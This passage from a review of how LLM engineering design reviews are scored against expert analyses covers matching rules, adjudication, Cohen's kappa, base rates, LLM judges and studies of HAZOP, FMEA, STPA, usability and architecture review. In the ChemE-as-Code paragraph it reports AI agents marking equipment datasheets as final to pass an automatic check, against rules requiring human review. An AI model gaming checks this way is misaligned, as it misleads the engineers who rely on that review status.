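One sentence can contain two findings. "The 3.3 V signal exceeds this input's limit, and the supply pin has no capacitor" may be right about the signal and wrong about the capacitor. A model may also report one fault three times in different words, and counting each version as a hit raises precision although the model has found nothing more. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) matches two descriptions to the same problem if a single fix would resolve both, a rule that also works for identifying duplicates.

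A program can do much of the matching. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) uses one to score each finding on how close its line number is to a known error (within five lines), how many keywords the descriptions share and whether the error types agree. The program accepts a match above a fixed score. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) use a program only for the clear cases, which make up about 70%. It accepts a finding in the right file, within five lines and of a compatible type, and counts a finding in any other file as false. Claude Opus 4.6 decides the rest and can award half a match. The program's rules are cheap to run and give repeatable results, but nobody reads the findings in other files, and some of those may be real errors.

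For a schematic, the pin would take the place of the line number. But a correct location is weak evidence that the model understood the fault. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, had eight models review 265 code changes that had introduced security flaws into projects such as Firefox and OpenSSL. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong cause. For example, one change to the program curl left a pointer to memory that the program would free too early. All eight models reported something in that file, but four described a memory leak, in which the program never frees the memory. A developer who acted on that report would look for the wrong error.

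Yang and colleagues also had the models review a repaired version of each change. Matching by location alone would have credited the models with finding the flaw in about three quarters of these reviews, even though the flaw had been fixed.

Their scorer, Claude Opus 5.5, therefore first writes three to six conditions that distinguish the flaw from similar ones. It then checks whether any finding meets them and whether the flaw is still present in the code under review. For the 3.3 V board, the conditions might be the pin, the 3.3 V signal and the 2.3 V limit. The finding "This pin needs a capacitor" would fail because it names the right pin but mentions neither the signal nor the limit.

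A finding such as "This pin tolerates only 1.2 V" is harder to score when it has the right pin and kind of fault but the wrong voltage. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* has a "partial" verdict for findings that identify the right area but not the exact problem, and it tells the scoring model to choose the more generous verdict when in doubt. A generous rule raises both precision and recall, so studies that treat partial matches differently are hard to compare. Reporting both rates with and without partial matches avoids this problem.

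### Adjudicating the unmatched findings

Yang and colleagues did not calculate precision, because their reference lists only one flaw per change and a finding that doesn't match it may still be a real flaw.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* how much adjudication can matter. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and also gave the AI reviewers a clean copy of each paper. They sorted the findings on the clean copies into confirmed, false and ambiguous, rather than counting them all as false. Software checked the numerical and mathematical claims, and panels of LLMs judged the rest with the paper or its cited sources attached.

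Excluding two small models trained on reviews, the share of findings that were clearly false ranged from 1.0% to 22.7% across systems, and was below 10% for most. Across the stronger systems, 30% of mathematical findings on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine-learning papers were false, compared with 3% of general findings. These rates may be too low, because ambiguous findings count toward the total but not as false, and no human checked this part of the adjudication.

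Running the design does not always show whether a finding is correct. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes an LLM audit that flagged 20 of 150 programs that had passed all their tests. When a finding named a specific input, the researchers ran both the program and the reference solution on it. The outputs differed for two findings and agreed for nine, and the other nine findings yielded no usable input. The paper does not classify any of the 20 as true or false. A different output need not violate the specification, and one matching output does not prove that the program is correct. The published rates should therefore include the number of unresolved findings.

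### A worked calculation

In an invented example, a board has 200 connections, and experts have listed 8 faults, each on a different connection. A model flags 30 connections, and 6 of its findings match the list. Adjudicators then examine the other 24 findings and decide that 4 are real faults the experts missed.

| | Before adjudication | After adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults | 8 | 12 |
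| Known faults the model found | 6 | 10 |
| Precision | 6 ÷ 30 = 20% | 10 ÷ 30 = 33% |
| Recall | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% | 10 ÷ 12 = 83% |
| False rejection rate | 24 ÷ 192 = 12.5% | 20 ÷ 188 = 10.6% |

The corrected recall is probably still too high. The adjudicators looked only at connections that the model had flagged, so faults that both the model and the experts missed are still not counted. The experts had listed 6 of the model's 10 real faults, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all the faults on the board, the 8 they listed imply a total of roughly 13. The true number could well be higher, because people and models both tend to find the obvious faults.

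The choice of reference list can change recall considerably. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) scored the same LLM output, a set of legal issues extracted from 50 court judgments, against two reference lists. Recall was 75.5% when the list included every issue that either of two annotators had found, and 84.1% when, for judgments that two annotators had read, it included only the issues both supported.

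A reviewer can also raise its recall by listing more findings. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a security tool from Anthropic that runs Claude Opus 5.5 through a more elaborate review found six flaws that none of the eight models had found in an ordinary review. Each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings. Grok 4.6 had the highest recall of the eight models, at 78%, but its first finding was right in only 46% to 56% of the reviews. Besides recall, an engineer choosing a reviewer would want to know how many findings it reports per design and how often the first one is right.

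### Agreement beyond chance

Some studies report how often the model and the experts agree. In the invented example, after adjudication, the counts are:

| | Reference: faulty | Reference: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the connection | 10 | 20 |
| Model does not flag it | 2 | 168 |

The model's findings match the reference on 10 + 168 = 178 of the 200 connections, or 89%. A reviewer that flagged nothing would score higher, at 94%, because it would match the reference on all 188 sound connections.

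Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p₀, with the agreement to expect by chance, pₑ:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. To find pₑ, suppose that the model flagged the same number of connections but picked them at random. It flags 15% of the connections, and 6% are faulty, so both would say "faulty" for 0.15 × 0.06 = 0.9% of them. Both would say "sound" for 0.85 × 0.94 = 79.9%. Together this makes pₑ = 0.808, and

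κ = (0.89 − 0.808) ÷ (1 − 0.808) ≈ 0.43

For the reviewer that flags nothing, p₀ and pₑ are both 0.94, so kappa is 0.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common faults are. On a test with equal numbers of faulty and sound connections, the same model with the same two error rates would have a kappa of about 0.73. Kappa also treats a missed fault and a false alarm alike, so it cannot replace the separate error rates.

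Kappa is more useful for checking how well the adjudicators agree. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification--Code Alignment* (2026), five reviewers ruled on reported mismatches between a program and its documents. The majority called 15 findings genuine and 7 false, and 2 ended in a tie. On the 18 findings that all five decided, pairs of reviewers agreed 61% of the time on average, and Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.13. The disagreement was concentrated in findings about screens and navigation. Votes on ten of these split 24 to 24, with two abstentions, while seven findings about matters such as record contents and editable fields received 34 "genuine" votes out of 35. A different panel could easily reverse the majority verdicts on the navigation findings.

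### When real faults are rare

Precision also falls when faults are rare, as it did on the earlier board with 1,000 connections. If b is the share of faulty items, or base rate, then

precision = recall × b ÷ (recall × b + false rejection rate × (1 − b))

In the invented board, 6% of the connections are faulty (b = 6%) and precision is 33%. If only 1% were faulty and the model's error rates stayed the same, precision would be 7%.

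The problem remains even at much lower error rates. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses LLM evaluators to search the tools' output for failures such as false claims and cut-off answers. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that once real failures became rare, a false-alarm rate as low as 1% was enough for false alarms to outnumber them.

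Rohlfs and colleagues ran 21 evaluators on 2,482 invented test cases, which produced about 52,000 verdicts. The original evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which 24 were real. After the team recalibrated them, the evaluators raised 88 flags, of which 43 were real. The other 45 were false, which is fewer than one per thousand verdicts but about half of all flags. The team tuned the evaluators on these same cases, so precision may be lower on new material.

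### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Mahmud audited all 1,309 correct detections by the 12 models to find out how often a model gets credit for catching a fault when its explanation is false. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each explanation without being told which model wrote it. They had the specification, both versions of the module and the failed simulation. Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements, and a human checked every explanation the judges considered false.

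Of the 1,309 explanations, 1,234 (94%) described the real defect, 50 described a defect that did not exist, 23 were too vague to judge, and 2 remained in dispute. The human check confirmed that 48 of the 50 described nonexistent defects.

| Model | Buggy modules flagged | Flagged for the right reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.5% | 92.1% |
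| GPT-4.1 | 98.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.7% | 41.2% |

Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, produced about half of the faulty explanations. It flagged 84 buggy modules but identified the defect in only 47. The other models' explanations were right 97% of the time.

Scoring only the verdict can also rank models wrongly on a single design. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only one bug, in a module that reset without waiting for the clock. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 received credit for rejecting this module, but both flagged a legal SystemVerilog construct instead of the reset. None of the three found the bug, and an engineer who followed the GPT models' advice would have left it in place.

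Mahmud's results also show why kappa is worth reporting. The two judges agreed on 93% of the explanations, but their kappa was only 0.54. Both considered most explanations sound, so they would have agreed about 84% of the time by chance.

### Language models as scorers

Reading thousands of findings by hand is slow, so many studies use an LLM to do the matching, and some also use one for adjudication. This adds a second model whose mistakes can distort the results.

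*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about using LLMs as judges. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each chose the better of two answers to 25 questions in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, where chance would give 50%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, or one question in 25. The experts' comments suggest that the choices differed because the experts objected to harmful or outdated advice that GPT-4 overlooked, and valued brevity where GPT-4 tended to prefer detail.

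Newer studies report much closer agreement, at least on narrower questions. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, the scoring model decided whether a finding matched a known vulnerability. Two security doctoral students independently labelled 50 findings and agreed on all of them, and the model agreed with them on 48. Yang and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as scorers on 2,143 reports, and the two gave the same verdict on 96.9%. The researchers examined 25 of the agreements and upheld all of them. They also examined 25 of the disagreements and sided with Opus in 21.

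Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but the task has changed too. GPT-4 had to decide which advice was better without a reference, whereas the newer scorers compare a finding with a known answer. Their results support using an LLM to match findings to a reference, but they provide much less evidence about whether an LLM can judge a finding that the experts never considered.

Scorers can also be too strict. In both disagreements with the security students, the model had rejected a real match. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) reports a larger bias of this kind in a related task, judging whether code correctly combines two programmers' conflicting edits. When checked against 292 human labels, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted a bad solution, but it accepted only 64.6% of the good ones. The paper treats this as the safer error because it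 cannot inflate the tested models' results.

A strict scorer does more harm in design review. When it rejects a real match, the model appears to have missed one fault and invented another. With a scorer that recognizes only 64.6% of the matches, a reviewer that finds 90% of the faults would seem to find 58%, and its hallucination rate would look far worse than it is. Adjudicating the unmatched findings can recover some of these matches if the adjudicators check for them.

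The text-matching rule that Kumar and colleagues tried gave too much credit to a judge that quoted much of each answer, even though the rule looks strict. To check that the small model that scored their main results was not also accepting everything, they gave it reviews paired with errors from unrelated texts. The model wrongly accepted none of 298 such pairs from one dataset and 3 of 300 from another. A team can run this check on its own scorer without expert labels.

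Mahmud's judges favoured their own company's models, by as much as 9 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yang and colleagues faced a similar risk because Claude Opus 5.5 was both their scorer and one of the models under test. Replacing the scorer with Sonnet 4.6 changed the result on only 7 of Opus's 265 reviews, some in Opus's favour and some against. This suggests that Opus did not favour itself, but both scorers come from Anthropic, so the comparison cannot rule out a preference for the company's models.

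Zubeldia and colleagues used three models from different companies as scorers, and all three agreed on 93.5% of 4,084 matching decisions. But models from different companies can still make the same mistake, and the human check covered only one paper. Expert labels for a random sample of both accepted and rejected matches would provide an estimate of the scorer's error rates, which readers need in order to interpret the reviewer's error rates.

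## How do LLM reviews compare with experts' own analyses?

Simulation can't determine whether a hazard analysis is complete or a screen is easy to use, so researchers compare the model's findings with those of experts who examined the same design. In several of these studies, the model did the whole analysis instead of checking someone else's. Their results are still relevant to design review because a hazard analysis is largely a list of findings about a design.

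### Process plants

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a plant section by section and works out how each quantity, such as flow or pressure, could deviate from its intended value. It records each deviation in a worksheet, with its causes, its consequences and the safeguards against it.

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same piping and instrumentation diagram, a drawing of a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and sensors. The models wrote worksheets dozens of pages long, which the researchers compared with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid when judged by meaning.

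Both results can be true because HAZOP worksheets share a stock vocabulary. For example, changing "open" to "closed" in "The inlet valve fails open and the tank overflows" turns a real hazard into an impossible one, but would barely change the sentence's text similarity score.

Gemini wrote the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet, but at the validity rates Lee and colleagues found, only 7 to 13 of those would be valid. An engineer would have to read all 34 to find them.

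The models mostly proposed procedures as safeguards. Procedures are generally weaker than a relief valve or an automatic shutdown because they work only if someone follows them. They are also easier to recommend without knowing the plant. Advice to inspect a valve regularly suits almost any plant, but choosing a relief valve requires knowing pressures and flow rates. One would therefore expect a model that gives generic advice to propose mostly procedures.

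Few teams can compare LLM reviews with experts' own analyses. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) describes a workflow that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. Liang and Sin rely on experts' qualitative assessments because industrial HAZOPs that could serve as a reference are scarce. In *AI-assisted HAZOP* (2025), Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues likewise had system experts review a model's analysis of a portable water plant for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. If an expert spent two minutes on each row, checking 200 rows would take almost seven hours, so fast generation saves time only if checking a row takes much less effort than writing it.

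Newer systems produce larger analyses, but experts have not necessarily checked them. In *ChemE-as-Code* (2026), AI agents designed an ammonia plant and wrote a HAZOP for it with 72 scenarios, 59 safeguards and 46 recommended actions. Of the agents' 104 initial risk ratings, 59 were high or very high, based on a risk matrix that the agents had assumed. No HAZOP team has reviewed this work, and the project's files mark every entry as "proposed". But a reviewer found that the agents had marked the 52 equipment datasheets as final to pass an automatic check, although the project's rules required the datasheets to stay drafts until someone had checked them.

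### Failing parts and unsafe commands

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part of a system can fail and the effects of each failure. Engineers then score each failure on how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur, and how easily existing checks would detect it.

*AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, 2026) tested general-purpose LLMs on writing FMEAs from diagrams of several automotive systems. It compared their output with a reference approved by experts with more than 12 years' experience in functional safety. The models were right 92% of the time when extracting signals from the diagrams and classifying components, and 70% to 90% of the time when assigning the three FMEA scores. Poorly drawn diagrams made the results markedly worse, and the models could not reliably suggest new ways to detect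 a failure.

Engineers use the three scores together to decide which failures to address first, so an error in one score can change a failure's priority. If the 70% to 90% range applies to each score separately and the errors are independent, all three scores would be right for 34% to 73% of failures.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, and looks for control actions that would be unsafe, for example because they come too late. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out an STPA on their own. The models also applied the functional resonance analysis method, which examines how ordinary variations in different activities can combine to cause an accident. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive than Gemini's and closer to the requested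 format, but neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier outputs. Failing to follow up is a serious weakness in STPA because each step builds on the one before. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them, and then the control actions that could cause those hazards.

The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) uses a program to build part of this structure. The model proposes the losses, hazards and controllers. The program then creates one slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action, so a system with 15 control actions and STPA's usual four types would have 60 slots. For each slot, the model must either describe an unsafe action or justify "not applicable". The method prevents the model from skipping combinations and, unlike the forms in Usman's experiment, requires a reason when there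 is nothing to report. The program creates no slots for a controller that the model never proposed, so the method can't correct that omission.

### Risk ratings by newer models

The largest test of current models on hazard analysis comes from the car industry. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers describe what could happen if a function fails in a given driving situation. They then rate how severe the injuries would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the people involved could still avoid harm. A table in the standard converts the ratings into a safety level. The levels run from QM, which requires only ordinary quality management, through A, B and C to D, the strictest.

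*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,000 such cases from industrial projects, all about a car that accelerates when it should not. Certified safety engineers had written the analyses in workshops. Two more engineers then reviewed each case independently, agreeing about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. Nine models received 1,000 of the cases, with three similar cases as worked examples for each one.

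The table shows macro-F1 scores for two of the ratings and for the safety level. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The last row shows the scores of a simple program the researchers wrote for comparison.

| | Severity | Controllability | Safety level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.514 | 0.216 | 0.261 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.495 | 0.182 | 0.260 |
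| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.405 | 0.169 | 0.259 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.456 | 0.171 | 0.238 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.398 | 0.172 | 0.217 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.393 | 0.127 | 0.208 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.509 | 0.103 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.447 | 0.087 | 0.164 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.471 | 0.080 | 0.135 |
| Fixed rules | 0.444 | 0.145 | 0.171 |

The program's rules are crude. For controllability, it uses only two of the four categories. It assigns one if there is no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance, and the second in all other cases. It still beat four of the nine models on controllability. GPT-5.5, the best model overall, assigned the right safety level in 42% of the cases.

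A difference in a single rating can change the result. In one example, a car is slowing from 40 km/h at an intersection while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts considered this easy to control and arrived at level B. The model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated the situation as hardly controllable, which gave level D. Wu and colleagues suspect that it focused on how bad a collision would be and did not account for the distance available for braking.

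Models also underrated hazards. With the standard prompt, they assigned QM to 14.9% of the cases the experts placed at levels A to C, and to 41.0% when the prompt asked them to write out their reasoning first. This error is comparable to a false acceptance, because a QM rating means the hazard needs no special safety measures.

In Mahmud's experiment, by contrast, tracing the code before giving a verdict improved the results of three models, possibly because a chip module's code determines its output, so careful tracing leads to the right answer. Controllability, however, depends on what ordinary drivers can manage, and a model cannot work that out from the scenario alone. Written reasoning raised Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy on the safety level from 24% to 53%, the highest of any model, but its macro-F1 was still only 0.247. Accuracy alone would have hidden this problem, because QM is a common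 label in these data and a model can gain accuracy by assigning it more often.

The models were better at describing hazards than at rating them, though not on every measure. With the standard prompt, they scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for describing the chain of events leading to the accident was 0.200, or about 1.8 on the original 1-to-5 scale. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, assigned the scores, and its ratings correlated strongly with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.

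The most common fault in these descriptions was missing context, such as a curve, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In the published example, the experts wrote that a car on a downhill road hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model wrote that a car on a straight road hits the vehicle ahead. The model had been given the distance but left it out. However, the scenario summary does not mention a slope, so the low score may partly reflect details that only the experts knew.

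Wu and colleagues conclude that current models are better suited to exploring hazards and helping with documentation than to assessing risk on their own. Seldon (2025) reached a similar view in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models* after comparing models' safety goals and requirements with those of experienced engineers.

### Safety arguments

An assurance case can run to hundreds of pages, and a reviewer has to check that evidence supports every claim. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published cases, including one for a pump that lets patients dose their own pain medication. Each review applied one of four criteria from the standard for a common assurance case notation: whether the argument is understandable, well formed, fully expressed and convincing. They used three prompting styles and ran each prompt five times, which produced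 960 reviews.

No public expert reviews of these cases existed to serve as a reference. Two assessors with experience in system assurance therefore agreed on guidelines, and one of them rated all the reviews from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on three measures:

- **Informativeness:** does the review explain the issues and possible improvements concretely?
- **Coherence:** how often does the review hallucinate, and how badly?
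- **Usefulness:** would the review help the person who develops the argument?

The simplest prompt explained the notation and the criterion. A second prompt added steps for identifying each issue, describing it and suggesting a fix. A third also included a worked example. The table compares the simplest prompt with the third, using the published ratings averaged over the four criteria.

| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
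|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 → 1.2 | 2.4 → 1.9 | 3.4 → 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 → 1.3 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 3.9 → 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 3.5 → 1.5 | 2.9 → 2.8 | 4.4 → 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.1 → 1.5 | 2.8 → 2.5 | 4.0 → 3.6 |

With the simplest prompt, the models often gave vague suggestions that would fit almost any assurance case. With the detailed prompt, they named the element at fault and proposed a fix, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 hallucinated about as much as with the simplest one. A reader may therefore trust the detailed reviews more without much more reason to.

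Gemini 2.0 Flash mixed a real finding with a hallucinated one when it reviewed the pump's safety case. Two goals in the case are labeled G3. The goal that the design prevents overinfusion has no supporting evidence, but the goal about underinfusion does. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, while DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the overinfusion goal.

The models had particular trouble judging whether the cases were fully expressed. The cases cite outside documents that the researchers could not obtain, and the models reported these references as problems. Developers who have the documents would find such comments useless. A reviewer without the documents should say that it cannot judge.

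The coherence ratings are a rough guide to hallucination because they also penalised omissions, such as failing to list every duplicated label. They also depend largely on one person. The four models' own ratings of the cases can't replace them. All four models found the cases mediocre, with average ratings between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale where 1 means perfect, but they agreed on individual ratings about as often as chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15).

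### User interfaces

Two studies of usability reviews seem to contradict each other. In *Can GPT-4o Evaluate Usability Like Human Experts?* (Guerino, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o found about a fifth of the problems that the experts found. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-4 found more problems than five experienced practitioners combined. Both studies used Nielsen's ten heuristics, which are general principles such as keeping users informed about what the system is doing.

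Guerino and colleagues had GPT-4o review 20 screenshots of a public web platform with maps and data on Brazil's mineral industry. Three usability experts had found 66 problems in the platform in an earlier study. GPT-4o reported 111 issues, which four researchers sorted into 43 duplicates, 27 false findings and 41 real ones. The published rate of false findings, 24.3%, includes the duplicates in the total. Without them, 27 of 68 findings, or 40%, were false.

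In 15 of the 27 false findings, the researchers could not see the reported issue or did not consider it a problem. Another nine concerned behaviour that a still image cannot show, such as a missing confirmation after an action. When the researchers tried the live system, the confirmations were there. The last three were too general to check, for example "high cognitive load". The LLM should have abstained on at least the nine findings about behaviour, since they could not be checked from screenshots.

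Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-4 on screenshots of a rental app and a language-learning app. They pooled the findings of the model, the practitioners and five trained research assistants, then kept only those they considered problems. The table applies the same calculation to both studies. For the mineral platform, the pooled list contains the experts' 66 problems and the 27 real problems that only GPT-4o found.

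| | Mineral platform (GPT-4o) | Rental app (GPT-4) | Language app (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings by the model | 68 | 140 | 139 |
| Share of them that were real | 60% | 69% | 63% |
| Real problems on the pooled list | 93 | 133 | 113 |
| Share found by the model | 44% | 73% | 77% |
| Share found by the experts | 71% | 57% | 63% |

In each of the three tests, between 31% and 40% of the model's distinct findings were false. The practitioners were much more precise, as 93% of their findings on the rental app and 96% on the language app were real.

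Pooling raises GPT-4o's recall from 21% to 44%, so the scoring explains only part of the contradiction. On the rental app, GPT-4 found 97 problems and the practitioners found 76, out of a total of 133, so both must have found at least 97 + 76 − 133 = 40 of the same problems. GPT-4 therefore found at least 53% of the practitioners' problems on that app and, by the same reasoning, at least 63% on the language app. Two differences in the set-up may explain the rest. Zhong and colleagues' practitioners saw the same screenshots as the model, whereas the experts on the mineral platform had reviewed the system itself. Zhong and colleagues' prompt also required at least two problems per heuristic, which over four tasks meant at least 80 problems per app, whatever the quality of the design.

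Some of GPT-4's false findings came from misreading the screen, such as when it reported that the phone's own Wi-Fi icon was "not standard". Others came from not knowing the conventions of mobile apps, such as making the most important button stand out. But GPT-4 was better than the practitioners at noticing small layout flaws. It was also as thorough on the last task as on the first, while the practitioners found fewer problems as they went on.

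GPT-4 was weakest on problems that involved more than one screen, such as a single feature appearing under several names. It found 6 of the 13 such problems in the two apps, while the practitioners found 11. ChatGPT and Gemini had similar failures in STPA, as did the models that missed unnecessary requirements for the space station's robotic arm. In each case, the reviewer had to relate separate parts of a design to one another or to its purpose.

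In *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (Platt, Luchs and Nizamani, 2025), GPT-4o read the source code of 30 websites three times each and rated every site on the ten heuristics, using the usual severity scale from 0 (no issue) to 4. Only 164 of its 885 usable ratings, or 19%, were 0. Many of the sites were prototypes or demonstrations, so some of the nonzero ratings were probably deserved, but no expert checked the findings. Two runs on the same site agreed 84% of the time on whether there was an issue, with a kappa of about 0.5, but gave exactly the same severity only 56% of the time. A team that used these ratings to decide what to fix first could therefore get a different order from each run.

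### Software architecture and systems engineering

*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) had models explain decisions that developers had already made. The researchers collected 100 architecture problems from Stack Overflow and GitHub, each with the chosen solution and the reasons contributors gave for it. These contributors served as the experts. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all several generations old. The researchers chose them so that every discussion would be newer than the models' training data.

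The researchers compared a plain request with a prompt that asked for advantages, disadvantages and trade-offs step by step, and with a team of five agents that searched the web and reviewed one another's work. The figures are averages over the five models.

| | Plain request | Step by step | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments per decision | 4.6 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| Precision against the experts' list | 28% | 24% | 27% |
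| Recall against the experts' list | 63% | 68% | 72% |
| Not on the list but helpful | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Correctness uncertain | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Misleading | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

The precision looks poor mainly because the experts' lists are short, with about two arguments per decision. A model that gives 4.6 arguments could therefore reach a precision of at most about 44%, even if it included every argument on the list. The models' extra arguments were seldom wrong. With the plain request, 92% of the models' arguments either matched the experts' list or seemed helpful to the researchers.

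That figure probably overstates the quality of the reviews. Zhou and colleagues counted an argument as helpful if it was correct and contributed to the decision, even if it was not a main reason for it. Some of the arguments were superficial, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo's mention of "future reusability" without any specific analysis. People who post an answer online usually give the reasons that decided the matter, and adding three or four true but minor points makes those reasons harder to find.

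The answers also depended on what the prompt asked for. When it asked only for the reasons behind a decision, just 16% of the answers discussed any weakness in it. In response to one such prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo said that running components as separate processes would use resources more efficiently, but didn't mention the overhead of passing data between them. It did include this overhead when the prompt asked for disadvantages. Engineers should therefore not treat a model's explanation of a design as a review of it.

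*Trust at Your Own Peril* (Topcu, Husain et al., 2025) examined how closely text can resemble an expert's and still be bad engineering. The reference was a set of documents for Bulldog, a fictional military ground robot that a team of systems engineers had created for teaching. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Claude each wrote 52 passages of these documents, using three increasingly specific sets of prompts. The researchers scored the results with MAUVE, a program that compares the statistical distributions of two collections of text and returns a score from 0 (different) to 1 (identical).

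With the first two sets of prompts, no model scored above 0.0003. With the most specific set, GPT-4 scored 0.91, GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.97 and Claude 0.99. The models and the robot were the same throughout, so the score seems to depend more on how closely the prompt specifies the passage's content and form than on the model's engineering knowledge. GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead over the more capable GPT-4 supports this reading.

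Two coders then compared the highest-scoring passages with the experts' documents, a third analyst combined their notes, and the researchers looked for counterexamples. Three kinds of failure remained. The models fixed requirements before anyone had worked out what the problem called for, and they gave numerical estimates without basis. They also specified more than necessary, which can rule out good solutions.

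The prompts may have encouraged some of this. An early version of one prompt called for a "specific" performance threshold for moving the robot by rail, but the description supplied with it gives neither the robot's size nor its weight, so the model could only invent a number or decline. The instructions also told the models to be verbose. The same failures would do harm in a design review, where an unfounded threshold becomes a requirement that the design then fails to meet.

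Topcu and colleagues used a single reference and models that companies have since replaced. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that numbers and ratings are still a weak point for LLMs, though they tested a different task.

### How the scoring changes the result

In several of these studies, the same output looks good or bad depending on the measure.

| Output | More favourable score | Less favourable score |
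|---|---|---|
| HAZOP worksheets (Lee and colleagues) | over 86% similar to the experts' worksheet | 19% to 37% of scenarios valid |
| Reasons for design decisions, plain request (Zhou and colleagues) | 92% on the experts' list or helpful | 28% on the experts' list |
| Usability problems (Guerino and colleagues) | 44% of the pooled list found | 21% of the experts' list found |
| False usability findings (Guerino and colleagues) | 24% of all reports | 40% of distinct findings |

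Text similarity is the least informative of these measures for an engineer, because a review can score well by using the right vocabulary even if its findings are false. Matching against the experts' list is stricter, but it penalises correct findings that the experts missed. Checking whether the extra findings are correct solves this, but it can give full credit to advice that is true of almost any design. A fairer score would count an extra finding only if it is correct and important enough to change the design, but none of these studies reports one.

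The scores also don't measure how a model treats a good design. Some of Wu and colleagues' cases needed no special safety measures. But most of the other studies used designs with known or likely problems, or asked the model to produce an analysis from scratch, so they can't show how often a model wrongly rejects a good design. Evidence on that rate still comes mainly from code.

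## Do domain documents and worked examples improve the review?

An engineer can try to prevent false findings by adding material to the prompt. Documents such as datasheets and standards give the reviewer facts relevant to the design. Worked examples, which are sample designs with expert verdicts, show it what the team counts as a fault. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge with the right source is more accurate, but their sources were mostly short. An engineering company may keep thousands of documents, so a program first has to find the relevant pages and pass them to the model, a process called retrieval.

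### How retrieval works

Suppose the reviewer of the board with the 3.3 V signal needs the second chip's input limit, and the company keeps 400 datasheets. A typical system works like this:

1. A program splits the documents into passages. Doris, Grandi and colleagues (2024), in *DesignQA*, used passages of 250 tokens (words or parts of words) with an overlap of 50, so that a rule cut off in one passage continues in the next.
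2. A small model turns each passage into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system converts the question in the same way and ranks the passages by how close their numbers are to the question's.
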